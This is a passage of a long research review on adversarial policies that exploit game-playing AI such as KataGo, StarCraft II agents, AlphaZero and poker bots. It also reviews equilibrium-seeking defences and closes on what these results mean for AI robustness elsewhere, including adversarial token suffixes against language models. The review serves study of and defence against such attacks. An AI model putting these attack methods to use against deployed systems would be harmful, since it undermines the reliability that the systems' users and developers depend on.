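The shares quoted earlier, such as 5% for the atari adversary, compare the attacker's compute with all the compute spent on the defender, a total of 28,296 GPU-days. About 77% of that total went to the original KataGo training, which was mostly spent learning to play Go. Training the defender in the loop took only 1%, and most of the rest went to finding attacks for it to practise against. The shares therefore show that beating a superhuman program takes much less compute than building one, but not that attacking takes less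 than defending.

### Do attackers really have the advantage?

The attacks still succeed if the program is frozen and the attacker can adapt to it, which is the situation Tseng and colleagues tested. The result could be different if the defender were allowed to respond. After the researchers disclosed their attacks and Wu added the positions to KataGo's training, it learned to beat both adversaries within months. If developers saw every new attack soon after its first use, they could keep fixing weaknesses with much less effort than it took to find them. Some games would still be lost before each fix, which matters little in Go, but similar failures could matter a great deal elsewhere.

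Wu's comment on the forum post helps explain why defending against known attacks hasn't been enough. Fights around a ring can take many forms, and an adversary finds one or two flaws somewhat by chance. Because it is then already winning, it gains little by finding others. Training against that adversary therefore fixes one or two flaws and leaves many more.

This suggests that the loop would take a very long time to finish. The nine adversaries required about 570 GPU-days each on average. If KataGo had 1,000 separate flaws (an invented number), finding them all at that rate would take 570,000 GPU-days, nearly 14 times the computation that went into the May 2024 network.

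But the flaws are partly related. Tseng and colleagues tested the defenders from the loop against the adversary trained on the December 2023 KataGo, which the defenders had never faced. They got better at resisting it over the first four rounds and then stopped improving, so practice on some rings helped with others, up to a point. The last adversary from the loop also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, without any training against it.

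The evidence supports a limited version of the researchers' conclusion. Attackers had the advantage over the programs they tested because those programs learned too little about rings in general from each example. But nine rounds are too few to show that the method can never work, especially as several of the attackers were poor.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to improve adversarial training. One is to find ways to train attackers with less computing power, so that a defender can practise against many more of them. The other is to get defenders to learn more from each attack, which would help even if attackers still took a lot of computing power to train. They also suggest updating a program while someone is trying to exploit it, and training with populations of agents, which a later section covers.

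### The networks of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of an adversary trained against a KataGo network released after May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the strongest design available at that time. KataGo released its first network of a new, larger type that month, and running it would have required extra engineering work.

KataGo has changed a lot since. According to its training site, two strong networks developed with the company ZhiziGo joined in March and April 2026, and KataGo switched to transformers in August. The newer networks have probably also had much more practice on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues estimate this practice from the amount of data added to training since December 2022. By the same method, the strongest network now listed has had roughly 2.8 times as much practice as the May 2024 network, assuming that ring positions still make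 up a similar share of games.

More practice of the same kind may not be enough, since the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much as the May 2023 one and still lost most of its games to a new adversary. KataGo's published ratings don't measure resistance to the attack, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays to capture a ring. A direct test would be to train the existing adversaries further against a current network. In 2024 that took 293 GPU-days, and it would probably take more with today's larger networks.

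## What have trained attackers done to agents in other games?

Trained attackers have beaten agents in StarCraft II and Street Fighter, and a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. But most of these agents were much weaker than KataGo, and few of the studies checked whether the attacker had found a specific weakness or was just the better player.

### Full games of StarCraft II

In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues trained an adversary that won 98% of its StarCraft II games against an agent trained by reinforcement learning. That agent beat each of the game's seven built-in bots more than 94% of the time. Both sides played Zerg on a small map made for training agents.

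The attacker received the victim's reward at every step but could not see the victim's network or observations. Guo and colleagues consider access to the reward realistic because rewards depend on game events, such as killing units and collecting resources. That seems optimistic for StarCraft, where players normally can't see how much their opponent has collected.

These rewards also caused trouble for the usual method of attack. Both agents can collect resources at the same time, so one agent's gain need not be the other's loss. An adversary that learns only to increase its own reward may build a healthy economy and leave the victim alone. Guo and colleagues therefore trained theirs to maximise

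adversary's expected reward − victim's expected reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that building up earns the adversary 10 points and the victim 9, while raiding earns the adversary 6 and the victim 1. Under the usual method, the adversary maximizes its own reward, so it builds up. Under the new method, it maximizes its reward minus the victim's, so it raids, because the difference is 5 for raiding and 1 for building up. In a zero-sum game, the victim's reward is always the negative of the adversary's, so the difference is twice the adversary's reward and the same policy is best under both methods.

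The adversary needed both parts of the formula. It won 31% of games when the researchers trained it only on its own reward, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the humanoid robots. It never won or drew when they trained it only to reduce the victim's reward. The two bases were in different corners of the map, and by the time a raiding force arrived, the victim usually had an army that could stop it. The successful adversary built its own army first and then disrupted the victim's.

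That sounds like ordinary good StarCraft, and two other results support this reading. When the researchers hid the adversary from the victim, the victim's share of wins and draws rose only from 2% to 24%. In the robot game You Shall Not Pass, the same change raised it from 26% to 98%. So the StarCraft adversary did not win mainly by confusing the victim with what it saw.

The researchers also retrained the victim on a mix of ordinary games and games against the adversary. It then won or drew 89% of games against that adversary, and its win rate against another ordinary agent rose from 46% to 83%. The victim probably had a lot left to learn before the retraining, since it improved so much in ordinary play.

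Guo, Wu and colleagues (*PATROL*, 2023) acknowledge that an attacker can easily get around this kind of retraining by training a new adversary. They propose a different way to train the victim, also called PATROL, that aims for an equilibrium from the start. In their StarCraft II tests, the opponents that PATROL agents trained with won about half their games, and adversaries trained against those agents won less often.

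### Drawing on purpose

The 2021 method also produced an adversary that used a loophole in sumo with four-legged bodies, where Gleave and colleagues' attack had done badly. The new adversary rarely won either, but it avoided defeat in 88% of matches by jumping out of the ring, because the rules give a draw to a player who falls without touching the opponent.

The scoring explains why only the new adversary learned this. Each player loses 1,000 points in a draw, the same as for a defeat, so an adversary trained only on its own points has no reason to prefer a draw to a defeat. But the difference between the players' points is zero after a draw and −2,000 after a defeat, so an adversary trained on that difference has a strong reason to jump.

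The choice of reward therefore strongly affects what an attacker finds, and a good reward is hard to design by hand. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had one language model write possible reward formulas and another choose the best after short training runs. For humanoid sumo, the formulas included penalties for tilting and bonuses for unbalancing the victim. The researchers report higher success rates than earlier methods. However, their attacker could see the victim's observations, which an ordinary opponent usually can't.

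### Small battles with a third party

Other researchers have attacked agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of short battles with no bases or resources. A team of agents, each usually controlling one unit, has to cooperate to destroy a computer-controlled enemy.

In adversarial minority influence, an attacker takes control of one team member and trains it to steer its teammates towards behaviour the attacker wants. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the attacker would have to infiltrate or hack the team, and that a team that loses a useful member may fail even if nobody misleads the remaining members. In their tests, making one agent act at random severely increased failures.

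Peng and colleagues' attacker instead controls neutral units, which belong to neither side and do not fight. These units can affect the battle only by how they move and act around the other units. The attacker earns a reward when the victims suffer damage or take longer to finish their task.

The neutral units see only part of the battlefield, so the attacker can't calculate this reward exactly at each step. It trains a separate network to estimate the rewards, by reducing

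(total reward for the battle − sum of the estimated rewards)².

If the total is 10 and the estimates add up to 7, the squared error is 9, and training adjusts the estimates to reduce it. The attacker then learns from the estimates at every step instead of waiting for the end of the battle.

The victims went from winning almost every battle to losing almost every one:

| Battle | Victims' win rate without the attack | Victims' win rate under attack |
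|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walking machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |

In the battle between eight marines a side, neutral units trained with the new reward formula lowered the victims' win rate by about 80 percentage points, while those trained with an older formula lowered it by only about 20. Most of the damage there therefore can't be explained by extra units simply getting in the way, which they might do even if they had learned nothing. In a harder battle, both formulas lowered the win rate by about 90 points, so that result doesn't show whether the units attacked cleverly or just got in the way.

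Retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without the attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL did better in the one-marine battle, where its agent won 82% of the time under attack. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them, its win rate fell to 38%. PATROL was designed for two-player zero-sum games, so its guarantees don't cover a battle with extra parties.

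All of these StarCraft agents were far weaker than AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in full games on standard maps. Guo and colleagues' victim had beaten only the built-in bots, and it chose from 165 ready-made actions that each combined several ordinary commands. The team-battle agents controlled at most ten units. Nobody has tested these victims on the human ladder, so we can't measure the gap.

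### Learning a best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked a much stronger agent, their own copy of AlphaZero. Even without search, its Go network beat the older programs Pachi and GNU Go in every game.

Their attack is called approximate best response. Like the later attacks on KataGo, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, so it needs gray-box access.

In a game with hidden information, the attacker also has to work out what the victim may be holding. Suppose a victim is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets on 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones (these numbers are made up). After a bet, the chance that the hand is strong is

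0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

The search then gives the victim a strong hand in about three quarters of its simulations. It doesn't use the victim's actual hand, because a real opponent couldn't see it.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method on two small games, one with dice and one with cards, in which they could calculate the victims' exploitability exactly. With neural networks, the attacker found 86% to 97% of the true value. In the card game this took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. The method is therefore only worth using in much larger games, such as Go.

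In the 2022 version of the paper, the attacker won 90% of Go games against the AlphaZero copy when the copy didn't search, and 65% when it made 800 search visits per move. According to an earlier version from 2020, the attacker kept playing until it had almost filled the board, and then both players passed. The copy lost because the software counted the attacker's dead stones.

This is very similar to the pass attack on KataGo, which failed completely once KataGo made 32 visits. The AlphaZero copy's mistake seems to have been harder to correct. Its network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly considered it until the end of the game, and then rated it as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss, but passing had already received so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

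The result shows that a strong Go program's search can miss an error its network makes with high confidence. It is weaker evidence of how well the program understood Go, because the error was about when to stop playing.

The same method failed against the better-trained versions of their chess program, and three separate runs gave similar results. Training the attacker first against weaker versions of the victim, as Wang and colleagues later did in Go, might have worked better.

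### Adding stones to a Go position

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested Go programs by altering board positions rather than by training an opponent. They took positions from games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself, and added one or two stones that should not change the best move. They then looked for cases where the added stones made a program choose a move that even a beginner could recognise as bad.

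Adding two stones could make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of games when it made 50 visits per move. Amateur players checked the examples the method found and agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior.

KataGo could play almost all such positions correctly and still fail this test in 58% of games, because the attacker needs only one change that works. If a position has 200 empty points, there are 19,900 pairs of points where two stones could go, which makes about three million possible changes over a game of 150 moves. Lan and colleagues had to narrow the search because trying them all would have taken too long.

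The attack is also less realistic than training an adversary, because a real opponent can add only its own stones, one per turn, and KataGo can reply to each. Wang and colleagues reject attacks that edit the board.

People give Go programs positions from outside the programs' own games, for example when they want advice on a game they have just played. Errors in slightly unusual positions matter for that use, even if no opponent could force them. A user can also let the program search for far more than 50 visits.

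### Street Fighter

*FightLadder* (2024) used the fighting game Street Fighter II to test whether better training methods produce agents that are harder to exploit. Ding, who co-wrote the paper, describes the study again in a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*.

Both players controlled the same character, Ryu, and saw only the screen. The researchers took the highest-rated agents from five training methods, plus one that had practised only against the game's built-in opponent. They trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of each agent, with only black-box access to it. The table gives separate results for victims playing on the left and right of the screen, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

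| How the victim trained | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | Not listed | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning together | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two agents learning at different speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

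League training produced a far stronger agent than fictitious self-play, with a lead of about 600 Elo points on the left side, but exploiters still beat it 94% of the time. This fits the earlier point that Elo ratings are a poor guide to exploitability. This league had only one main agent and three exploiters for each side, so the result doesn't show how well AlphaStar's much larger league would have done.

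The victims were not very good players, either. The built-in opponent was rated 1,395 on one side and 1,541 on the other, and only the league agent on the left was rated higher than the built-in opponent on the same side. An exploiter could therefore have won just by learning to play better than its victim. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show that the exploiters lost to ordinary opponents.

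Ding reports that human players also tried to beat the agents. The agents defended against some attacks, but players could beat them fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. The thesis gives no win rate, but these wins are still better evidence of a specific weakness than the trained exploiters' results, because such a simple plan should not keep working against a sound player.

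### Searching for bad situations in football

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a team of agents plays badly. Its target was TiZero, a leading program for the football video game Google Research Football.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is. For each area, it keeps the situation in which TiZero does worst compared with some other program, called a reference policy. It then repeats three steps:

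1. Pick a saved situation and change it slightly, for example by moving players.
2. Estimate the regret, meaning how much better the reference policy does there than TiZero.
3. Save the new situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already saved for its area.

Dividing up the pitch prevents the search from returning hundreds of versions of the same mistake. Some of the mistakes it found involve offside, where an attacking player is too far forward to receive a pass legally.

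Like Lan and colleagues' method, MADRID sets up the situation directly instead of reaching it through play, so an opponent might not be able to cause the same mistake in a match. MADRID also misses any mistake that TiZero shares with all the reference policies, because the regret is then zero. This would be a serious limitation in Go, where several separately trained programs misjudge the same rings.

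### Do trained attackers always find a weakness?

Researchers have found a weakness in at least one agent in every game covered in this section. However, the better-trained chess programs withstood the attack, and the four-legged sumo agents mostly did too.

These failures appear in papers that also report successful attacks. A paper that reported only a failed attack would be harder to publish, partly because readers couldn't tell whether the victim was robust or the attacker had trained badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers attack 20 agents and beat eight. If they publish all eight successes but only one of the 12 failures, readers see attacks succeed in eight of nine cases, or 89%, when the true rate is 40%.

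KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary, regardless of how many attacks on other programs failed. But unreported failures could distort our picture of how common such weaknesses are and how much training it takes to find them.

Other choices can make attacks look less effective than they are. For the robot games, Guo and colleagues deliberately attacked the available agent that had done best against an existing adversary. The cyclic adversary's late breakthrough also suggests that some failed attacks might have succeeded with more training.

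It would help if researchers named the victim and the training budget before starting an attack, then published the result whether or not the attack worked. There is the least evidence about the strongest agents, because outsiders can't train against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. The table below leaves out the KataGo adversaries and studies that mainly propose a defence.

| Study | Target | What the attacker can do | Result | Main limitation |
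|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2021 | StarCraft II agent on a small map | Play the victim and see its rewards | Won 98% of games | Weak victim, and the attacker may have been the better player |
| Peng and colleagues | Teams in small StarCraft II battles | Control neutral units with a partial view | Cut win rates from at least 95% to at most 10% | No bases or resources, and some of the effect may be obstruction |
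| Timbers and colleagues | Copy of AlphaZero playing Go | Run the victim's network on any position | Won 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits | Early version won through end-of-game scoring |
| Lan and colleagues | KataGo at 50 visits | Add stones to the board | Caused a losing move in 58% of games | No opponent could edit the board |
| Ding | Six kinds of Street Fighter II agent | Play the victim | Won 88% to 100% of games | Most victims were weaker than the built-in opponent |
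| Samvelyan | TiZero, a football program | Choose the starting situation | Found mistakes such as offside errors | An opponent may be unable to create the situations |

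## Do methods that seek an equilibrium resist exploitation better?

A training method that reached an exact equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game would produce a policy that can't be exploited. Some methods get very close when the game is small enough to store every decision in a table. Larger games need approximations, and the evidence on how well these resist exploitation is mixed. A simple attack beat several strong poker programs that aimed for an equilibrium, but it failed against a later one. Nobody appears to have trained an attacker against the best programs for the board game Stratego.

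### Learning from regret

Most of the strongest poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, which builds on a simpler rule called regret matching. After each round, the player works out a regret for every action:

regret = payoff the action would have earned − payoff the player actually earned.

The player adds up these regrets over all rounds and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

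Suppose a player begins rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with equal probability. In the first round, the player's rock loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. In the second round, the player's scissors lose to rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret from round 1 (rock against paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
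| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 (scissors against rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The probabilities keep moving, much as they do in fictitious play, but when both players follow this rule their average policies approach an equilibrium.

A hand of poker involves several decisions in a row, so counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate regret totals for every situation a player can tell apart. It weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". Keeping regret low in every situation also keeps it low for the whole game.

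The method works extremely well when the table fits in memory. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes how the program Cepheus essentially solved a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The finished strategy takes up 11 terabytes, and a table for Go would be too large to store.

### Adding one best response at a time

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method related to AlphaStar's league, keeps a growing set of complete policies instead of a table of decisions. It starts with one or more policies and repeats four steps:

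1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of that table, meaning a mixture that no policy in the set can beat.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response to the mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the set.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only "always rock", the best response is "always paper". The equilibrium of those two is to play paper every time, so the next best response is "always scissors". With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. No policy beats that on average, so the loop ends. Self-play against the latest copy would have cycled through the three policies forever.

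The guarantee depends on exact best responses and enough rounds. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem, and a large game may need an enormous number of policies. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) got faster convergence in a few games, including a bargaining game, by responding to a stricter kind of equilibrium in which players must also act sensibly in situations they should never reach. An ordinary equilibrium doesn't require this, even though an adversary may rely on creating such situations.

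### Slowing the cycle down

The third approach changes the rewards so that learning settles down instead of going in circles. DeepMind used it for DeepNash, a program for Stratego, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics, compares each player's policy π with a fixed reference policy. When a player chooses action *a* and the opponent chooses *b*, the player's reward becomes

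game reward − η log(π(a) ÷ reference(a)) + η log(opponent's π(b) ÷ opponent's reference(b)).

A player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and gains when the opponent does the same. The number η sets the strength of this effect. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Change the rewards using the current reference policies.
2. Let both players learn until their policies stop changing. The probability of each action grows or shrinks at the rate π(a) × (value of a − average value of all actions).
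3. Make the resulting policies the new references, and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. The researchers set η to 0.2 and used references that choose heads 99.9% of the time. Learning settled at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Solving the same equations with these results as the new references gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%.

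Unlike the other two methods, DeepNash's method produces a final policy that approaches equilibrium without averaging over earlier ones. However, the proof of this convergence applies to learning with exact values, and DeepNash had to estimate them with a neural network.

### A simple attack on poker programs

Poker is the clearest test of whether aiming for an equilibrium works in a large game. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, which creates far too many situations to store a strategy for each one in a table. Developers therefore solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then used that solution in the real game.

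Lisý and Bowling tested such programs with an attack called local best response. The attacker can look up how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand. After every action, it uses these figures to update the chance that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then chooses the most valuable action, on the assumption that nobody will bet again. A bet is worth

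F × pot + (1 − F) × [W × (pot + bet) − (1 − W) × (call + bet)],

where F is the chance that the program folds, W is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't, and "call" is the amount the attacker must add just to stay in.

For example, suppose the pot is 10, the attacker owes nothing and has a 50% chance of winning. Checking is worth 5. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds 40% of the time. It calls with its better hands, so the attacker's chance of winning after a call drops to 40%. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 5.2, so the attacker bets.

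Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) ran the same attack on their own program, DeepStack. The results below are in big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Professionals consider 0.05 big blinds per hand a sizeable margin.

| Program | Most that local best response won per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4.7 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4.0 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3.3 |
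| A player that always folds | 0.75 |
| DeepStack | Nothing, and it lost more than 0.35 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in their matches. Each would have lost less to this attacker by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 but was also easier to exploit, so the tournament results did not show how exploitable the programs were.

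Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical. An equilibrium of the simplified game is safe only against opponents that group hands the same way, and this attacker played according to its exact cards.

DeepStack avoids much of this by computing a new strategy for the actual situation at every decision, using neural networks to estimate what happens later in the hand. It also beat a group of 33 professionals by 0.49 big blinds per game over 44,852 games.

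DeepStack's result against local best response is encouraging but doesn't prove that the program is safe. Lisý and Bowling also tested another program, which distinguished every hand but had considered only two bet sizes. When the attacker used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, even though a true best response would have won 0.09. When it could choose from dozens of sizes, it won 2.4. Moravčík and colleagues tried several sets of bets against DeepStack and none worked, but the attacker still looked only one action ahead. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker might find a weakness.

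### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Perolat and colleagues expected DeepNash, their Stratego AI, to resist exploitation, but they did not measure how exploitable it was because calculating a best response was infeasible.

The researchers found one way to exploit an unfinished version, even though its training was designed to reach an equilibrium. The network gave every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders. Each blunder was rare, but a game can last 2,000 moves, so an opponent could avoid fights, make harmless moves and wait for one. The researchers fixed this by removing moves with a probability below 3% and rounding the remaining probabilities. They also added hand-written checks after a former world champion, Vincent de Boer, found other mistakes.

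DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the Gravon games were a weak test. Most top players had left the site, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were facing a program or that its strategy never changed. In a public demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

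Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, did better in a harder test. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer had more time to look for weaknesses. He first played 50 games against the network without search, which won 26, lost 21 and drew three. He then played 50 against the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way. He could use what he had learned from the first 50 games, but the full program won 31, lost 14 and drew five.

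This is better evidence than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games, because an expert knew what he was facing and had time to adapt. But people had played KataGo for three years without finding the cyclic attack. Nobody appears to have trained an attacker against DeepNash or Ataraxos. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos would be a practical target, since its code is public and it cost less than $8,000 to train. Training DeepNash cost an estimated $3 million or more.

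Evaluations of other recent successful agents also measure only playing strength. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with an ordinary learning method. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Exact measurements in mid-sized games

A direct comparison needs games that are large enough to require learning but small enough to compute an exact best response. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote code to calculate exploitability in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of distinguishable situations, but a calculation takes less than two minutes.

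The researchers then trained seven methods in about 7,000 runs. Four came from game theory: PSRO, DeepNash's algorithm, and neural versions of fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation. The other three were general policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well. One of them was PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five.

None of the game-theory methods did better overall than the policy-gradient methods. DeepNash's algorithm and neural fictitious play sometimes came close to matching them, but the neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation was never competitive.

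Rudolph and colleagues also ran table-based methods on some of the games. In the figures below, 0 means an equilibrium and 1 means a best response always wins.

| Method | Hidden tic-tac-toe | Hidden Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Table: improved counterfactual regret minimisation, 512 rounds | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Table: fictitious play, 512 rounds | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Neural network: magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method | About 0.14 | About 0.20 |
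| Neural network: PSRO, level that only the best tenth of settings beat | 0.79 | 0.75 |

There is a large gap between the first row and the rest, although the rows don't all compare equal amounts of computation. An equilibrium method that can visit every situation leaves almost nothing to exploit. When a neural network has to generalise from a sample of situations, the theory behind the method seems to matter much less.

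The result doesn't mean that ordinary self-play is safe. Magnetic mirror descent chooses its next policy to maximise

expected value − α × distance from a reference policy − (1/η) × distance from the current policy.

One penalty keeps the policy varied, and the other keeps each update to it small. This is close to what DeepNash does, and PPO has similar features. The penalties work only at the right strength. The least exploitable agents typically had a bonus for varied play of between 0.05 and 0.2, while the default in popular software is between 0 and 0.01. Sokota and colleagues noticed that Ataraxos often became easy to exploit if they reduced this kind of penalty too quickly.

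Rudolph and colleagues qualify their conclusion because four of the five games are similar, every run stopped after 10 million steps, and they tested only one version of each game-theory method. They had also predicted the result and tuned the competing methods themselves, so they published all the runs for others to check.

### Populations and guarantees

Some researchers have used these ideas to defend against adversarial policies. Tseng and colleagues list population training among the promising defences and cite a 2022 workshop paper by Czempin and Gleave, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim met too few kinds of adversary, so they trained it against a population of them. In two environments far simpler than Go, new attackers then needed more training to beat the victim, and larger populations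 gave more protection. The defence did not rule out successful attacks.

Other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that are hard to meet in a large game. PATROL, the 2023 defence that came up in the StarCraft II experiments, guarantees a minimum level of performance against any adversary. The guarantee holds only if the game is two-player and zero-sum and training finds an equilibrium among all possible policies, which a neural network may not have done even when it has stopped improving.

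*Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, proves that a form of adversarial training converges to the victim's most robust policy. The proof requires the attacker to learn much faster than the victim, so that it always stays close to a best response. In Go, several attackers in the nine-round defence got stuck well short of a best response, so the theorem gives little assurance that training against them made the victim robust.

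### Would this work for Go?

Tseng and colleagues suggest training Go programs with PSRO or DeepNash's method, but they tested neither, and nobody appears to have tried either at KataGo's scale.

DeepNash's method looks like the poorer fit. It stops players from cycling between strategies in games where they need to be unpredictable. A perfect Go player doesn't need to be unpredictable, and KataGo is vulnerable because its self-play hardly ever produces vulnerable rings of stones. Regularisation makes the self-play copies play more unusual moves, but an attack needs dozens of them in the right order. If each of 50 necessary moves had a 10% chance (an invented figure), the whole sequence would appear about once in 10⁵⁰ games.

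PSRO deals with this problem more directly because it trains a best response to a frozen opponent, as the attacks on KataGo already do. The nine-round defence was a simplified version of the same loop, in which each attacker trained against only the latest defender. Full PSRO would also keep every earlier policy in its table, which prevents forgetting, but the defenders lost to variations that were new to them.

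The main benefit would therefore have to come from more varied attackers, which take a lot of computation to train. The atari adversary alone took about 1,400 GPU-days. At that rate, a hundred attackers would take 140,000 GPU-days, more than three times the computation that went into the May 2024 KataGo network. Filling in the payoff table would take little computation by comparison. A hundred policies make 4,950 pairs, so 100 games per pair would be about half a million games, a tiny fraction of the number KataGo's volunteers have contributed.

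The equilibrium mixture could also play Go poorly at first. In the earlier cycle of KataGo, the amateur and the adversary, the equilibrium uses each of them about a third of the time, so it would play at amateur level or worse in two games out of three. It would become useful only once training produced a policy that could beat all three, which the earlier defences failed to do.

A trial on a smaller board would take much less compute. The original adversary built its rings only on boards of at least 12×12, so 13×13 might be large enough. Researchers could give PSRO and ordinary adversarial training the same amount of compute, then train new attackers against each resulting program.

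## What do these results imply for AI systems outside games?

KataGo's losses to weak opponents suggest that improving the performance of other AI systems won't necessarily remove similar vulnerabilities. The danger depends on who can attack a system and what they would gain.

### The argument from Go

Tseng and colleagues thought that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program. Gleave, who worked on both the humanoid and Go attacks, makes much the same case in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Put together, the argument is:

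1. Go programs play far better than any human.
2. An attacker can choose only from the legal moves.
3. Go has clear rules and a single goal, so making a program harder to beat shouldn't make it worse at its task.
4. The programs learn by playing against an opponent, so training should already punish exploitable mistakes.
5. Go programs still lost to new attacks, even after researchers tried to defend them.
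6. Developers should therefore not expect greater skill and simple defences to make AI systems robust in less favourable settings.

The first premise is true of ordinary play, but a system that is skilled at ordinary play can still have gaps. Gleave notes that KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting. A system that has learned about many subjects might have fewer such gaps, but results from Go can't show whether it would.

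The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a game has many turns. An attacker with 200 legal moves on each of 100 turns can choose from about 10²³⁰ sequences. One common attack on language models adds 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to a request, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

The third premise is true in principle, since a perfect Go player would also be impossible to exploit. But real Go networks have limited capacity, and the nine-round defence made KataGo somewhat weaker. The premise seems to hold less well in image recognition. According to Gleave, the leading model in 2022 with guaranteed resistance to small pixel changes scored 84% on ordinary images, while the best models without that guarantee scored 91%.

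The fourth premise gives the least support, because a copy of a program usually has the same blind spots as the original. A system that learns from many different people might encounter situations that self-play misses.

One clear counterexample is enough to show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness. It is harder to conclude that AI systems in other fields will be less robust than Go programs, because a Go program has to make a move and can lose the game with one blunder, while other systems may be able to ask for help or recover.

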